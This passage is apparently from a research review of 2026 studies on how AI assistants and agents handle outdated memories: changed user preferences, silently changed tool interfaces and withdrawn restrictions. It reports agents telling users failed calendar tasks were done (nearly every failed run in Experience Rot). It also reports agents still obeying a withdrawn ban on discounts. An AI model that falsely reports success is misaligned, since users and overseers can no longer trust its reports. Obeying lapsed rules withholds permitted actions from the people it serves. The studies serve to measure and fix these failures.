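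Presupposing questions are ambiguous in the same way. If a user who broke a leg says months later that they ride every day, the leg may have healed. Even if it hasn't, a bike maintenance plan would do little harm, although an answer that gave one without noting the change would fail the test. Giving that user cycling directions for this week would be a more serious mistake. GPT-5.4 handled only 17% of silent questions about propagated changes correctly.

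### Finding an update without using it

To check whether an assistant gives outdated advice because it fails to find the update, Chao and colleagues examined what LightMem retrieved before each answer. For silent questions, the later conversation containing the update was among the top 20 results in 67.8% of cases, but LightMem still answered 78.6% of those wrong. For presupposing questions, it retrieved the update in 77.5% of cases and answered 99% of those wrong.

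LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when it stored the new information and compared it with the three most closely related notes. The outdated note was among them in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those notes for an update. Both versions stayed in the memory store, and the old one ranked first for 88.2% of direct questions.

An assistant may answer incorrectly even when its memory correctly records that a preference has changed. In a small test in *HabitusMem* (2026), a memory system recorded in all ten cases that a user had retracted a preference, but the assistant answered only one of the ten later questions correctly.

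*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its simulated users hold preferences that are settled, uncertain or revised. For example, a user who prefers savoury food mentions that she has been trying local bakeries, and later says she has developed a taste for sweet things. The assistant can follow the old preference, ask an open question, check whether the preference still holds, offer several options or switch to a new one.

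The researchers compared how well models chose among four written replies, two of which took a suitable approach, with how well they wrote their own. The table shows how often the models' approach was suitable.

| State of the preference | Choosing a reply | Writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% |

Random choice would score 50% on the first task, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. But another check supports the idea that models can carry out the right approach but fail to select it. When the researchers told them which approach to take, they carried it out 95% of the time. Without that instruction, they mainly followed the old preference in 59% of replies when it was uncertain and in 52% when the user had revised it. Five prompting methods, including step-by-step reasoning and a supplied history of the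 user's preferences, did not consistently improve the results.

Models do better when users state the change explicitly. Guo and colleagues gave four reasoning models 24 purchasing and scheduling problems in which the constraints changed explicitly. Each model chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts, and the remaining attempts failed for reasons such as invalid or incomplete output. The gap between knowing about a change and acting on it therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the model has to infer that the change affects a decision.

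### CUPMem: revising memories when news arrives

CUPMem, the prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes that inference before anyone asks a question. It sorts memories into categories such as health and daily routine, and marks each one as current or stale. After every conversation it goes through four steps:

1. It extracts anything that may have changed in the user's life.
2. It collects older memories that the change could affect. These include memories in the same category, memories in categories that a language model considers related, and a few others from the whole store.
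3. A language model decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current situation as unknown.
4. When the user next asks something, the system treats only current memories as facts. Stale ones serve as history, and a category marked unknown stops the assistant from falling back on the old value.

After the message about the broken leg, CUPMem would check the user's commute as well as their health. The user hasn't said how they will travel instead, so CUPMem could mark the commute as unknown. A later request for a maintenance plan would then conflict with that explicit entry, so the assistant wouldn't have to connect two distant conversations while answering.

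CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from direct and presupposing questions. On silent questions, it reached only 32% for same-attribute conflicts and 43% for propagated ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 71% and 55% with no memory system. Marking the cycling note as stale helps only if the assistant checks that label when planning a journey.

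A better model seems to close part of this gap. *TRACE* (2026) reports that CUPMem with a Qwen model scored 80.6% overall and 75% on silent questions, on a subset of 60 propagated conflicts. It used about two million tokens, apparently per scenario, or about 13 times the length of the longest history. CUPMem uses many of these tokens to check old memories after conversations that change nothing.

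A changed preference can also affect memories more than one step removed from it. In *PACMI* (2026), a method modelled on CUPMem missed at least one outdated memory in every case. Unlike the original, which searches related categories, that version did not pass changes on to dependent memories. The result supports including such a search but provides little evidence of how well the original performs it.

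### Is the problem retrieval or belief updating?

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate two explanations for outdated answers. A model may fail to find the relevant preference, or it may find the original preference but fail to update it after an event in the user's life. The test has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month conversation history averaging about 163,000 tokens.

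A program keeps a hidden record of each user's preferences and how they depend on one another. When something happens to the user, the program changes several preferences and generates a conversation that mentions the event but not the new preferences. Each question then offers five replies to a user's message, written to suit different preferences. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits its original value.

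One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia and at first likes emotional support through stories. Then her restaurant burns down, she wins a heritage award and she runs for city council. According to the hidden record, she now prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, a reply that tells a story is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8%. Ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. When models answered questions about changed preferences incorrectly, they chose the original preference 38.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models exceeded 25%, which Li and colleagues interpret as a failure to update beliefs.

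Models clearly tend to return to the original preference, but this doesn't rule out a retrieval problem. A model that found the user's old preference but overlooked the fire, even though it was in the history, would also choose the old style. The analysis of LightMem is stronger evidence on this point because it included a check of what the system had retrieved before each answer.

Models also did badly on preferences that had never changed. Average accuracy was 28.9% on these and 26.0% on changed ones, so change accounts for only about three percentage points. Most of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than tracking a user's changing state, although Li and colleagues call that the primary bottleneck.

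Long histories don't explain the failure to update either. In a version with shorter histories, averaging about 95,000 tokens, where the relevant preference was at most 14 days old, accuracy was 31.4% on unchanged preferences and 25.7% on changed ones. The share of wrong answers that returned to the original preference rose to 47.7%, so the failure was more visible even though the test wasn't much easier.

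The way the questions were chosen probably lowered the scores. Li and colleagues kept a question only if five language models all answered it incorrectly without seeing the history. This removes questions that a model could guess, but it also selects questions where a model's first guess is wrong, so a model that makes little use of the history will tend to score below chance. When they required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 38.9%.

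People also found the questions hard. The majority answer of three annotators was correct 56% to 64% of the time, and the annotators often disagreed. It is not obvious that someone who runs for office will stop enjoying stories, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable guesses about a person whose new preference exists only in a program's records.

Multiple-choice questions may also understate how often models return to old preferences in conversation. On another preference test, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate whether it chose from a list or wrote its own answer. But old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when it wrote freely, compared with 29.4% when it chose from a list.

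### Scoring what an assistant should have left out

A recommendation can include everything the user currently wants and still rely on a preference they have dropped. Most memory tests would give it full marks. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that deducts points for using outdated information. Its test, Memora, simulates ten professionals over a week, a month or a quarter.

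Each question comes with a list of valid information that the answer should include and a list of outdated information that it should leave out. Let *P* be the share of the first list that the answer includes, and *F* the share of the second that it correctly omits. The score is

max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *F*))

where λ is the number of outdated items divided by the number of items on both lists. Suppose a user has moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the lists contain three valid items and one outdated one. An answer that covers all three valid items but also recommends a historical biography has *P* = 1, *F* = 0 and λ = 1/4, so it scores 0.75. An assistant that remembers nothing can't do well by leaving things out, because its *P* is zero.

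Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems on recalling facts, reasoning over them and making recommendations, with a maximum combined score of 300. The average deduction for outdated information rose from 18.2 points after a simulated week to 29.5 after a quarter, while scores before the deduction fell from about 147 to 103. The share of the score lost to outdated memories therefore rose from about 12% to 29%.

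The deduction can change which system looks best. After a simulated month, MemoryOS scored 112.8 before the deduction and Nemori scored 105.4, but MemoryOS then lost 28.4 points and Nemori only 15.4, which put Nemori ahead. For plain language models, the deduction fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points as histories grew longer, because the older conversations no longer fit into the models' context. Useful information was lost along with outdated information, so the smaller deduction did not reflect better memory.

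The researchers also read 75 wrong answers, 25 from each task. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations, such as the biography for the fiction reader. In the other two tasks, incomplete retrieval caused far more errors than outdated memories did, including all 25 reasoning errors. A memory system that discarded old preferences perfectly would still fail many of these questions because it would not retrieve enough current information.

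### Facts that depend on other facts

In STALE, the assistant needs common sense to connect an injury with a commute. *MEME* (2026) makes part of the task easier by stating the connection in the conversation. For example, a user says they will switch to Thrynexol, an invented medicine, if they develop high blood pressure, and later reports that they have it. The assistant should infer that the medicine has changed too, even though the user never says so.

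Six memory systems running on GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered an average of 3% of questions about unannounced preference changes when the user had given a rule for what replaces the old preference. When the user had given no such rule, the correct answer was that the current preference is uncertain, and the average was 2%. The systems received credit only if they had also known the old preference before the change, which excludes cases where they had never stored it.

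Most systems had stored both the rule and the event that triggered it, but some failed to retrieve the event and others retrieved it but did not use it. Poor retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1-mini scored only 3% on each kind of question even when it received the full transcript. The questions are answerable, since Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 91% across the test's six tasks, which also include simple recall, when it received only the relevant facts.

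Better prompts and retrieving more records did not close the gap. The largest improvement came from letting Claude Opus 4.7 maintain a single file of notes. When it learned of a change, it worked out the consequence and wrote the new value into the file, so a later search could find the answer directly. This only partly fixed the problem and cost about 23 times as much as the basic version. CUPMem also works out the consequences when it learns of a change, which makes it expensive too.

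### Simulated users and automatic graders

All these tests use simulated conversations, because researchers need to know what a user wanted at each point and real users rarely leave a record of this. Uddin and colleagues argue that real conversations would be harder, since people contradict themselves and drop subtle hints. Real conversations might also be easier in some ways, since a cyclist who receives a bad route can reply that they have a broken leg. Memora's simulated users hold about 22 conversations a day, which is probably more than most people have with an assistant.

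*CAPTURE* (2026) includes a study in which 40 people each held four to six conversations with an assistant over two to three weeks. These histories are more natural, but a few weeks is a short time to observe lasting changes in what people want.

Language models also graded the open-ended answers in several of the tests. They agreed with humans in 95.8% of cases for STALE and 88.3% for Memora. But grading models can disagree widely with each other when the criteria are unclear. *HabitusMem* describes ten memories that all recorded an item as a birthday gift for the user's sister. One grading model accepted one of the ten, and another accepted nine. The large differences between systems on STALE are credible because its grading was checked against human judgments, but a difference of a few points on any of these tests could come from the grader.

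### Preferences that still hold

Every scenario in STALE contains a belief that has become invalid, so an assistant that treated all its memories as unreliable could do well on the test while annoying its users. *PACMI* acknowledges a similar limitation. In its test, every memory that depends on a replaced fact counts as outdated, so the test can't detect a system that discards too much. For example, a user who moves from Seattle to Portland will need a new dentist but may still want vegetarian recipes.

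Models can also abandon conclusions too readily. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports that they tend to change an answer after losing some supporting evidence, even when the answer remains justified. The tests used existing benchmarks and tasks that involved selecting among fictional candidates, rather than user preferences. But an assistant could make the same mistake if a user retracted one remark about liking quiet hotels while several others still supported the preference.

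Recording the conditions under which a preference applies can help avoid both errors. In *HabitusMem*, assistants answered all ten questions about a conditional preference correctly when the memory had a separate field for the condition, and seven of ten when it had plain notes.

Dey and colleagues asked people in five languages which replies they preferred, collecting about 1,500 judgments on 500 conversations. When a preference was settled, people chose a reply that simply followed it 90.4% of the time and one that checked first only 2% of the time. When the evidence was uncertain, they chose a reply that followed the old preference 8.5% of the time. Most of their other choices were split among an open question (27.0%), a check on whether the preference still held (28.4%) and a reply offering several options (26.6%).

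## Tools that change after an agent has learned to use them

When an agent uses a tool in an outdated way, the user may see only a message that the task is done, so the mistake can be harder to notice than a recommendation for the wrong kind of book. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task with a tool, changed the tool without announcing it, and then gave the agents a similar task.

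In one run, a user asks an agent to schedule an event with two participants. The agent lists them in the calendar service's "attendees" field, and the service stores the event correctly. The service then renames the field to "guests". When the user asks for a second event, with Grace and Erin, the tool's definition in the agent's context already lists "guests", but the agent writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the call but ignores the old field, so it stores an event with nobody invited. The agent replies that it has scheduled the event. Without the earlier task, the same model uses "guests" and succeeds.

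In the tool experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the agent found out when an outdated choice failed. Here the service returns the same confirmation for right and wrong calls, so a memory system that counts successes would record a wrong call as another success.

### The same task with different experience

Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, task list and mail client. Agents use these services through tools whose definitions list each field and the type of value it takes. The definitions follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Each service has two versions that differ in one detail.

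Some changes rename or replace a field or its values. "Attendees" becomes "guests", an event's end time becomes a duration, or priorities from "urgent" to "low" become "p0" through "p3". Other changes alter only what a number means. Priority 1 can be the highest or the lowest, weekday 0 can be Monday or Sunday, January can be month 1 or month 0, and a duration can be in minutes or seconds.

The researchers compared three kinds of experience on the same final tasks:

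- With no experience, the agent starts with the final task.
- With valid experience, it first completes a similar task on the same version of the service.
- With out-of-date experience, it first completes a similar task on the other version.

The agent did the earlier task itself, and the researchers kept only runs in which it succeeded. They tested every change in both directions, so an unusually difficult version could not explain the results.

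They also varied the documentation, which the agent can search at any time. Complete documentation lists the fields and explains what the values mean. Incomplete documentation gives only a range, for example that priority is an integer from 1 to 4, and the user explains the meaning in the earlier request but not in the final one. With either kind, the agent can retrieve the service's stored values in plain words such as "Highest" or "Tuesday".

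Six models took part: Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse-Glimmer-30B and MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often they completed the final task.

| Documentation and change | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: meaning of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete: field or value, visible only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
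| Complete: field or value, also visible in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete: meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience guessed that the tool followed the usual convention. They were right every time when January was month 1 but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with valid experience didn't have to guess, but after the tool changed, agents with the same kind of experience scored 40 percentage points lower than agents with none.

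The first call in these runs was reasonable, because neither the tool definition nor the documentation had changed and the agent could not have detected the new meaning before it wrote anything. Its mistake was to report success without checking the result. When the documentation was complete, the first call is harder to excuse, because the agent could have found the right answer with one search, and in some runs the answer was already in the tool definition.

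One change, to the mail service's default recipients for replies, did no harm. Agents with outdated experience always specified the recipients, so the new default never applied and they succeeded in every run.

### From an old call to a false report

Agents without experience searched the documentation before their first write in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where a number had changed its meaning. Agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the experience was valid. Many said they were relying on past experience. In one GLM run, the agent noticed that the current definition no longer listed the duration field and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

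A single successful call was enough to mislead agents, even without the old documentation. Where the change was a new field name or structure, agents had completed 135 of the 144 earlier tasks without searching the documentation, so those conversations contained no old instructions. In 61% of them, the agent still used the old field after the change.

Whether the agent recovered depended mostly on read-back, checking the stored result of an action after carrying it out. In 350 runs with complete documentation and typed tool definitions, agents that made an old call succeeded in 94 of the 97 runs with read-back and failed in 183 of the 184 without it. In the most common path, 52% of runs, the agent looked nothing up, made an old call, didn't read back and failed the task.

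The agent rarely told users that a task had failed. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, it reported the task as done in its final reply. With incomplete documentation, it did so in 405 of 438 failed runs and told the user that the change had not taken effect in only 12.

The averages combine very different models. The next table shows results with out-of-date experience, where "complete" means complete documentation with typed definitions.

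| Model | Success, complete | Success, incomplete | Read-back, complete | Read-back, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 70% | 40% | 53% | 55% |
| Inkling | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 25% | 2% | 23% | 20% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Qwen3.8-Flash made calls to the old interface about as often as the other models, but it checked every result. Excluding this model lowers average success with incomplete documentation from 23% to about 9%. Inkling and DeepSeek never read back their results, and with complete documentation they succeeded only in runs where they used the current interface on the first try.

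### Notes, retrieved records and skills

In these runs the earlier task was still in the conversation. To test other kinds of memory, Xu and colleagues used tasks that required the earlier experience. The user mentions in the earlier request that two people are "my review panel", and later asks for an event with the panel. An agent that doesn't remember who is on the panel can't do the task, and agents without the earlier experience succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time.

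| Where the agent keeps its experience | Valid | Out-of-date | Searched documentation first (out-of-date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 2% |
| Memory file it wrote | 99% | 72% | 24% |
| Three retrieved entries from its notes | 96% | 76% | 34% |
| Skill (a saved script and a note) | 91% | 61% | 27% |

Every form of memory lost some of its value after a change, but even out-of-date memory was far better than none. The agents remembered the right people in 95% to 100% of runs and only put them in the wrong field. Instead of deleting the whole record, a better memory system would keep the facts about the review panel and recheck how to call the calendar.

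The agents often mixed the two when they wrote their notes. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value, as did 92% of the notes that came with a skill. Agents working from notes still did better than those with the full conversation, and they searched the documentation more often. The researchers did not test why, but a short note may leave out enough detail that the agent has a reason to look something up.

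The more out-of-date experience agents had, the less often they succeeded. Their success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task in the conversation to 33% after three and 26% after ten, while agents with valid experience succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. By ten tasks, no agent searched the documentation first. An evaluation that gives an agent only one earlier task may therefore understate how often an agent with months of routine use would fail when its tools change.

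### Which remedies worked, and what they cost

Xu and colleagues tried several additions while leaving the outdated experience in the conversation. The system prompt in the table contains the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context. A model call is one request to the language model, and a task with valid experience normally takes about three calls.

| Addition | Success, complete | Success, incomplete | Model calls, complete | Model calls, incomplete |
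|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | not tested | 3.9 | not tested |
| Documentation in the system prompt | 54% | not tested | 3.5 | not tested |
| Documentation beside the request | 99% | not tested | 2.9 | not tested |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | not tested | 4.0 | not tested |
| Same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
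| Service returns the stored object | 79% | not tested | 4.6 | not tested |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 69% | 6.5 | 10.6 |

Telling agents about the update barely helped. The notice gave a date and referred them to the documentation, but only 7% searched it before writing.

An instruction to read the documentation first made every agent search when it was placed next to the request. When the same instruction was in the system prompt, agents followed it 98% of the time in the earlier task but only 4% of the time in the final task, and they made outdated calls more often than with no instruction. Looking up the old version may have made them more confident in it. One agent wrote that it could search again, "but I already know the format from the previous search".

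Of the remedies in the table, placing documentation beside the request uses the fewest resources, but it works only if the documentation contains the answer. When the documentation gave just the range of a number, agents read it every time but succeeded in only 25% of runs. When nothing had changed and the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction to read the documentation raised model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and input text by 40%.

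Read-back was the only remedy that helped much when the documentation was incomplete. The agents still made the old call first, then saw the wrong result and tried to fix it, which is risky for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Although every agent checked its first result, 31% of the tasks with incomplete documentation still failed, and Muse-Glimmer-30B succeeded only 21% of the time.

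The researchers say read-back requires more than twice the usual number of model calls, but that figure compares a task that needs correcting with one that doesn't. On the same outdated tasks with complete documentation, read-back raised the number of calls from 4.0 to 6.5, and some of the extra calls were used to repair the error. The study did not measure read-back with valid experience, where it should add fewer calls because there would be nothing to repair.

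Services can make writes easier to check by returning the stored object after each one. This raised the success rate to 79% and added no calls when the agent's experience was valid. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object that showed the wrong result and didn't write again.

### Why hand-written histories hide the problem

Researchers who study agent memory often write the agent's history themselves. This is convenient, but a careful researcher may write a more careful history than the agent would. Xu and colleagues compared agents' own earlier tasks with two versions they wrote themselves. In both, the agent eventually made a correct call, then either read back the result or reported that it was done, depending on the version.

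| Earlier task | Success after a change | Runs with read-back |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 46% | 30% |
| Hand-written, with read-back | 88% | 84% |
| Hand-written, without read-back | 58% | 17% |

The agents copied the checking step along with the call. A study that used the first hand-written history would have found a loss of 11 percentage points after a change, compared with 54 points when the agent gained the experience itself.

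The checking step accounts for most of this difference. Removing it lowered success from 88% to 58%, which is still 12 points above the result with the agent's own history. Without the step, agents read back less often than after their own earlier task, so they must have used the current interface more often on the first try, for reasons the study doesn't explain.

One example of checking worked almost as well as an explicit instruction to check, so an agent might become more reliable if its saved skills and examples included a read-back step. Nobody has yet shown that this works over many sessions, but it would be easy to try.

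### Experience-following as an explanation

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles one in memory, the agent's output tends to resemble the old output too. They call this experience-following, and measured it in agents that wrote code to query medical records, planned a car's path or identified network attacks.

Reusing past outputs helps an agent when those outputs were correct. The medical-records agent answered 17% of questions correctly with a fixed set of 100 examples. When it also stored its own answers that matched the known solutions, accuracy rose to 39%. When it stored all its answers, accuracy fell to 13%, because it copied errors from memory and then saved the copies.

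In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, a strict check when answers were stored could keep wrong ones out. Such a check would not have helped the calendar agent, because its record was correct when the agent made it. Every earlier task in *Experience Rot* would also have passed the check.

Experience-following fits several of the results, including that agents copied more when they had done more earlier tasks and that they reproduced incidental details such as the format of the start time. But it doesn't explain why documentation beside the request overrode the old call when the same text in the system prompt did not. Xu and colleagues say they have not established why agents stop checking. They point to a similar effect in people, who often keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available, but they don't claim the cause is the same.

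### How realistic are silent changes?

The services in the experiment were small and synthetic, and each pair of versions differed in one detail. Real updates often change several things at once, and some produce an error that would alert the agent. The tasks were short, and the agents ran in one simple loop without planning or verification steps. They could check as often as they liked within a limit of 16 model calls, and no tool stopped working completely. The researchers preregistered most of the tests with complete documentation, but not the tests with incomplete documentation, which produced the 63%, 100% and 23% figures.

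Real services do accept bad requests silently. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent 219 altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. In one search for people by job title and company size, "vp" returned 28,417 results and "vice_president" returned none, with no error. When the size range was in the wrong format, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size limit.

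Whether a service returned an error depended on how it stated its rules. When a program could check the rule, such as a fixed list of permitted values, all 111 bad requests produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 bad requests failed silently. A reversed priority scale could therefore easily go unnoticed in practice. A service that replaced "urgent" with "p0" in a fixed list would probably reject the old value, but the service in *Experience Rot* accepted it. Four of the five services that *SilentProbe* tested with an unrecognized field ignored it, so the renamed calendar field is a more realistic example.

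Listing the permitted values in the tool definition reduced errors from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89 among agents new to a service. In *Experience Rot*, agents with out-of-date experience had such a list and still used an old value in 79% of first calls. For these agents, the error that a service returns when it enforces the list may matter more than the list itself.

### When memory helps with changing tools

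Tools change often enough to matter to agents that have learned to use them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%. Many changes only reworded a description or added an optional field, so an old call would often still work.

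The same researchers also found a benefit from memory. They had a language model update 123 servers over five rounds and scored agents from 1 to 10 on 201 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 7.23 with the original tools and 6.24 with the updated ones. Adding a memory of earlier workflows raised the score with the updated tools to 6.71, recovering almost half the loss. Memory helped slightly more than a module for reflecting on mistakes (6.60) or one for planning (6.52).

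*MCPEvol-Bench* and *Experience Rot* measured different things, so their apparently conflicting results may both be right. The plain agents in *MCPEvol-Bench* began each task with no history, so outdated experience can't have caused their lower scores. The updated tools were harder to use. In one case, a train-ticket tool gained optional minimum and maximum prices, and GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains. The updates were also meant to keep old calls working. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the workflows in memory came from the old tools or the updated ones. If they came from the updated tools, the result shows only that valid experience helps.

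Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, tested memory from earlier versions more directly. Their system, ProEvolve, starts with an online shop, adds capabilities, then adds shortcuts, and finally removes some tools. Agents received either a raw record of their earlier interactions or a summary of it. The table shows average success over all four versions of the shop.

| Model | No memory | Raw record | Summary |
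|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9% | 60.6% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.5% | 49.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.1% | 47.6% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.9% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

Memory often reduced the number of tool calls, but it lowered success in seven of the ten comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the main exception, but nearly all of its gain from the raw record came before the shop changed. After the shop removed some tools, the raw record lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's success from 46% to 37%. Four of the five models did worse with the raw record at that stage, although GPT-5 improved from 45% to 53% with a summary. The losses are much smaller than in *Experience Rot*, perhaps because a call to a missing tool fails visibly.

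Real software updates also lowered agents' scores. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) had agents learn workflows on version 15.7 of GitLab, a website for managing code, and reuse them on two later versions. Agents with either of two existing kinds of workflow memory scored 10.6 to 14.4 percentage points lower than the same systems did when they learned on the new version.

Their own system lost 1.7 points on one new version and gained 0.6 on the other. It divides a workflow into steps and stores a plain-language description of each one, sometimes with code. Before and after each step, a program checks conditions that it can observe on the website. If a check fails, the agent works from the description of that step instead of the saved code. The agent keeps using the rest of the workflow and doesn't have to decide whether to check.

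This test was probably easier than the calendar task because changes to a web page, such as a moved button, are often visible. Many systems for repairing skills act only after an error, but *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that a stale skill may never produce one. A check that compares the stored event with the user's request would catch the missing guests even though the service accepted the call.

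## A restriction that has been withdrawn but is not checked

An agent that books a meeting using an outdated method can discover the problem by reading back the stored event, but obeying an old ban produces no result to check. To learn that the ban has ended, the agent has to look up the evidence behind it, and an agent with many memories can't do that for all of them. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested which memories agents check when they can check only two.

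### Six memories and two checks

In the main scenario, an agent takes over the search for new customers at Northwind Analytics, a fictional software company. It inherits six one-line memories from earlier agents and analysts. One, from day 31, records that promotional pricing brought in 31% more new accounts and 18% more revenue, but renewals fell by 12 points, so the company should not repeat the promotion. The others describe successes, such as a shorter introduction for new users, and contain no such warning.

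Each memory has a provenance link to the archived record it came from. The discount memory links to a report on an experiment in which a 40% price cut attracted customers who soon left. On day 68, a follow-up analysis traced the apparent loss of customers to a mistake in how the analysts had grouped them. The ban ended, and discounts became an approved response to price competition. The follow-up supersedes the original report, but the provenance link still points to the original. Nobody updates the memory, so the agent reads the same text as it did before the ban ended.

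On day 76, a competitor is offering low prices and fewer new users are finishing the introduction. The agent names the action it intends to take and up to two memories whose source records it wants to see. If it asks about the discount, the archive returns the original report, a notice that a newer record has replaced it, and the newer record, so one request is enough to discover that the ban has ended. On day 79, the competitor cuts its prices again. The agent must then choose among five actions, including the discount, and can't make any more checks.

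Nakayashiki tested six Claude and GPT-5.6 models in 1,800 episodes of this scenario. In half of them the company had withdrawn the ban, and in the other half the ban was still valid. Half the episodes also replaced the bad result and the ban in the memory with neutral details. Agents checked the discount's source in 20.1% of episodes when the memory stated the ban and in 66.9% when it didn't. Picking two of the six memories at random would have led them to check that source 33.3% of the time, so stating the ban made agents less likely than chance to check it.

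After the company withdrew the ban, 77.3% of decisions still followed it. The figure was 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario, where a memory warned against relying on a cheap supplier whose deliveries had since improved.

### Agents followed the new record when they saw it

These agents might have read the follow-up and distrusted it, or never seen it. To find out which, Nakayashiki redirected one of the two checks to the discount's source, whatever the agent had asked for. The table shows how often decisions in the main run matched the current record.

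| Memory and current record | Agent's own checks | One check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Memory states the ban; ban withdrawn | 22.7% | 96.7% |
| Memory states the ban; ban still valid | 99.3% | 100% |
| Memory omits the ban; ban withdrawn | 86.0% | 92.7% |
| Memory omits the ban; ban still valid | 78.7% | 100% |

When the memory stated a ban that no longer held, the failure lay in what the agents chose to check. Redirecting a check raised agreement by 74.0 percentage points. All 32 agents that had chosen on their own to check the discount accepted the correction and offered the discount, compared with 2 of the 118 that had checked something else.

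When the ban was still valid, redirecting a check to the discount's source changed almost nothing, so seeing the source alone did not push agents towards a discount. In a later run, Nakayashiki redirected a check to an irrelevant record instead, which raised agreement by 7.3 points, an increase that could be chance. Redirecting it to the discount's source raised agreement by 80.7 points.

The score counts every action other than the discount as following the old ban. This is a little harsh, since five agents in the main run saw the new record and still chose a different action, for instance because the experiment had tested discounts as a way to win customers rather than keep them.

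The table also shows that stating the ban in the agent's memory improved decisions by about 21 points while the ban was valid, but made them about 63 points worse after the company withdrew it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an agent with two checks is better off with the ban in its memory only while the chance that the ban has ended is below about 25%. If a ban has a 1% chance of ending on any given day, that chance reaches 25% after four weeks.

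### Why the agents looked elsewhere

No agent that inherited the withdrawn ban was planning a discount on day 76. In one episode, Claude Haiku 4.5 decided to send new users messages inside the product. It cited the damage to renewals as a reason to avoid discounts, but did not check whether the ban still applied. It used its two checks on memories that supported its own plan, one about messages and the other about the introduction for new users.

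A follow-up study, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), tested how much the current plan affects what agents check. The agents saw descriptions of two plans, and a single letter marked which one was active. With one check available, they looked up the discount's source in 88.0% of episodes when the discount plan was active and in 10.0% when the other plan was.

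Even an agent that sensibly checks the evidence for its plan before acting may miss that a ban has been withdrawn, because the ban removes an option from the plan and gives the agent less reason to check the evidence for the ban. Unlike the agent that kept avoiding the booking service, this one could read a file to learn that the ban was withdrawn, without breaking its rule, but it usually doesn't.

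The scenario makes this harder than necessary, because agents use up their checks before the second price cut makes a discount attractive. An agent that could consult the archive again on day 79 might well look up the ban.

In the main run, Claude Opus 5 never checked the withdrawn ban's source and Claude Sonnet 5 checked it 76% of the time, so redirecting a check helped Opus by 88 points and Sonnet by 16. How often a model checked could also depend on the scenario. Haiku never checked the discount's source in these episodes, but it checked the supplier's record every time in one version of the supplier scenario.

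Redirecting a check also helped all ten models in another test, by 62.0 points on average. Oddly, when Llama 4 Maverick hadn't checked the ban, it offered the discount about half the time, whether or not the ban was still valid. So some of its correct answers came from ignoring the ban rather than from learning that it had ended.

The gain in the supplier scenario was smaller at first, at 61.3 points. The scenario mistakenly had the current contract expiring in three days, although bringing in the new supplier had taken six weeks. Several agents gave this as their reason for not switching. After Nakayashiki corrected the deadline, the gain was 73.3 points.

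### More checks, dates and a one-sentence rule

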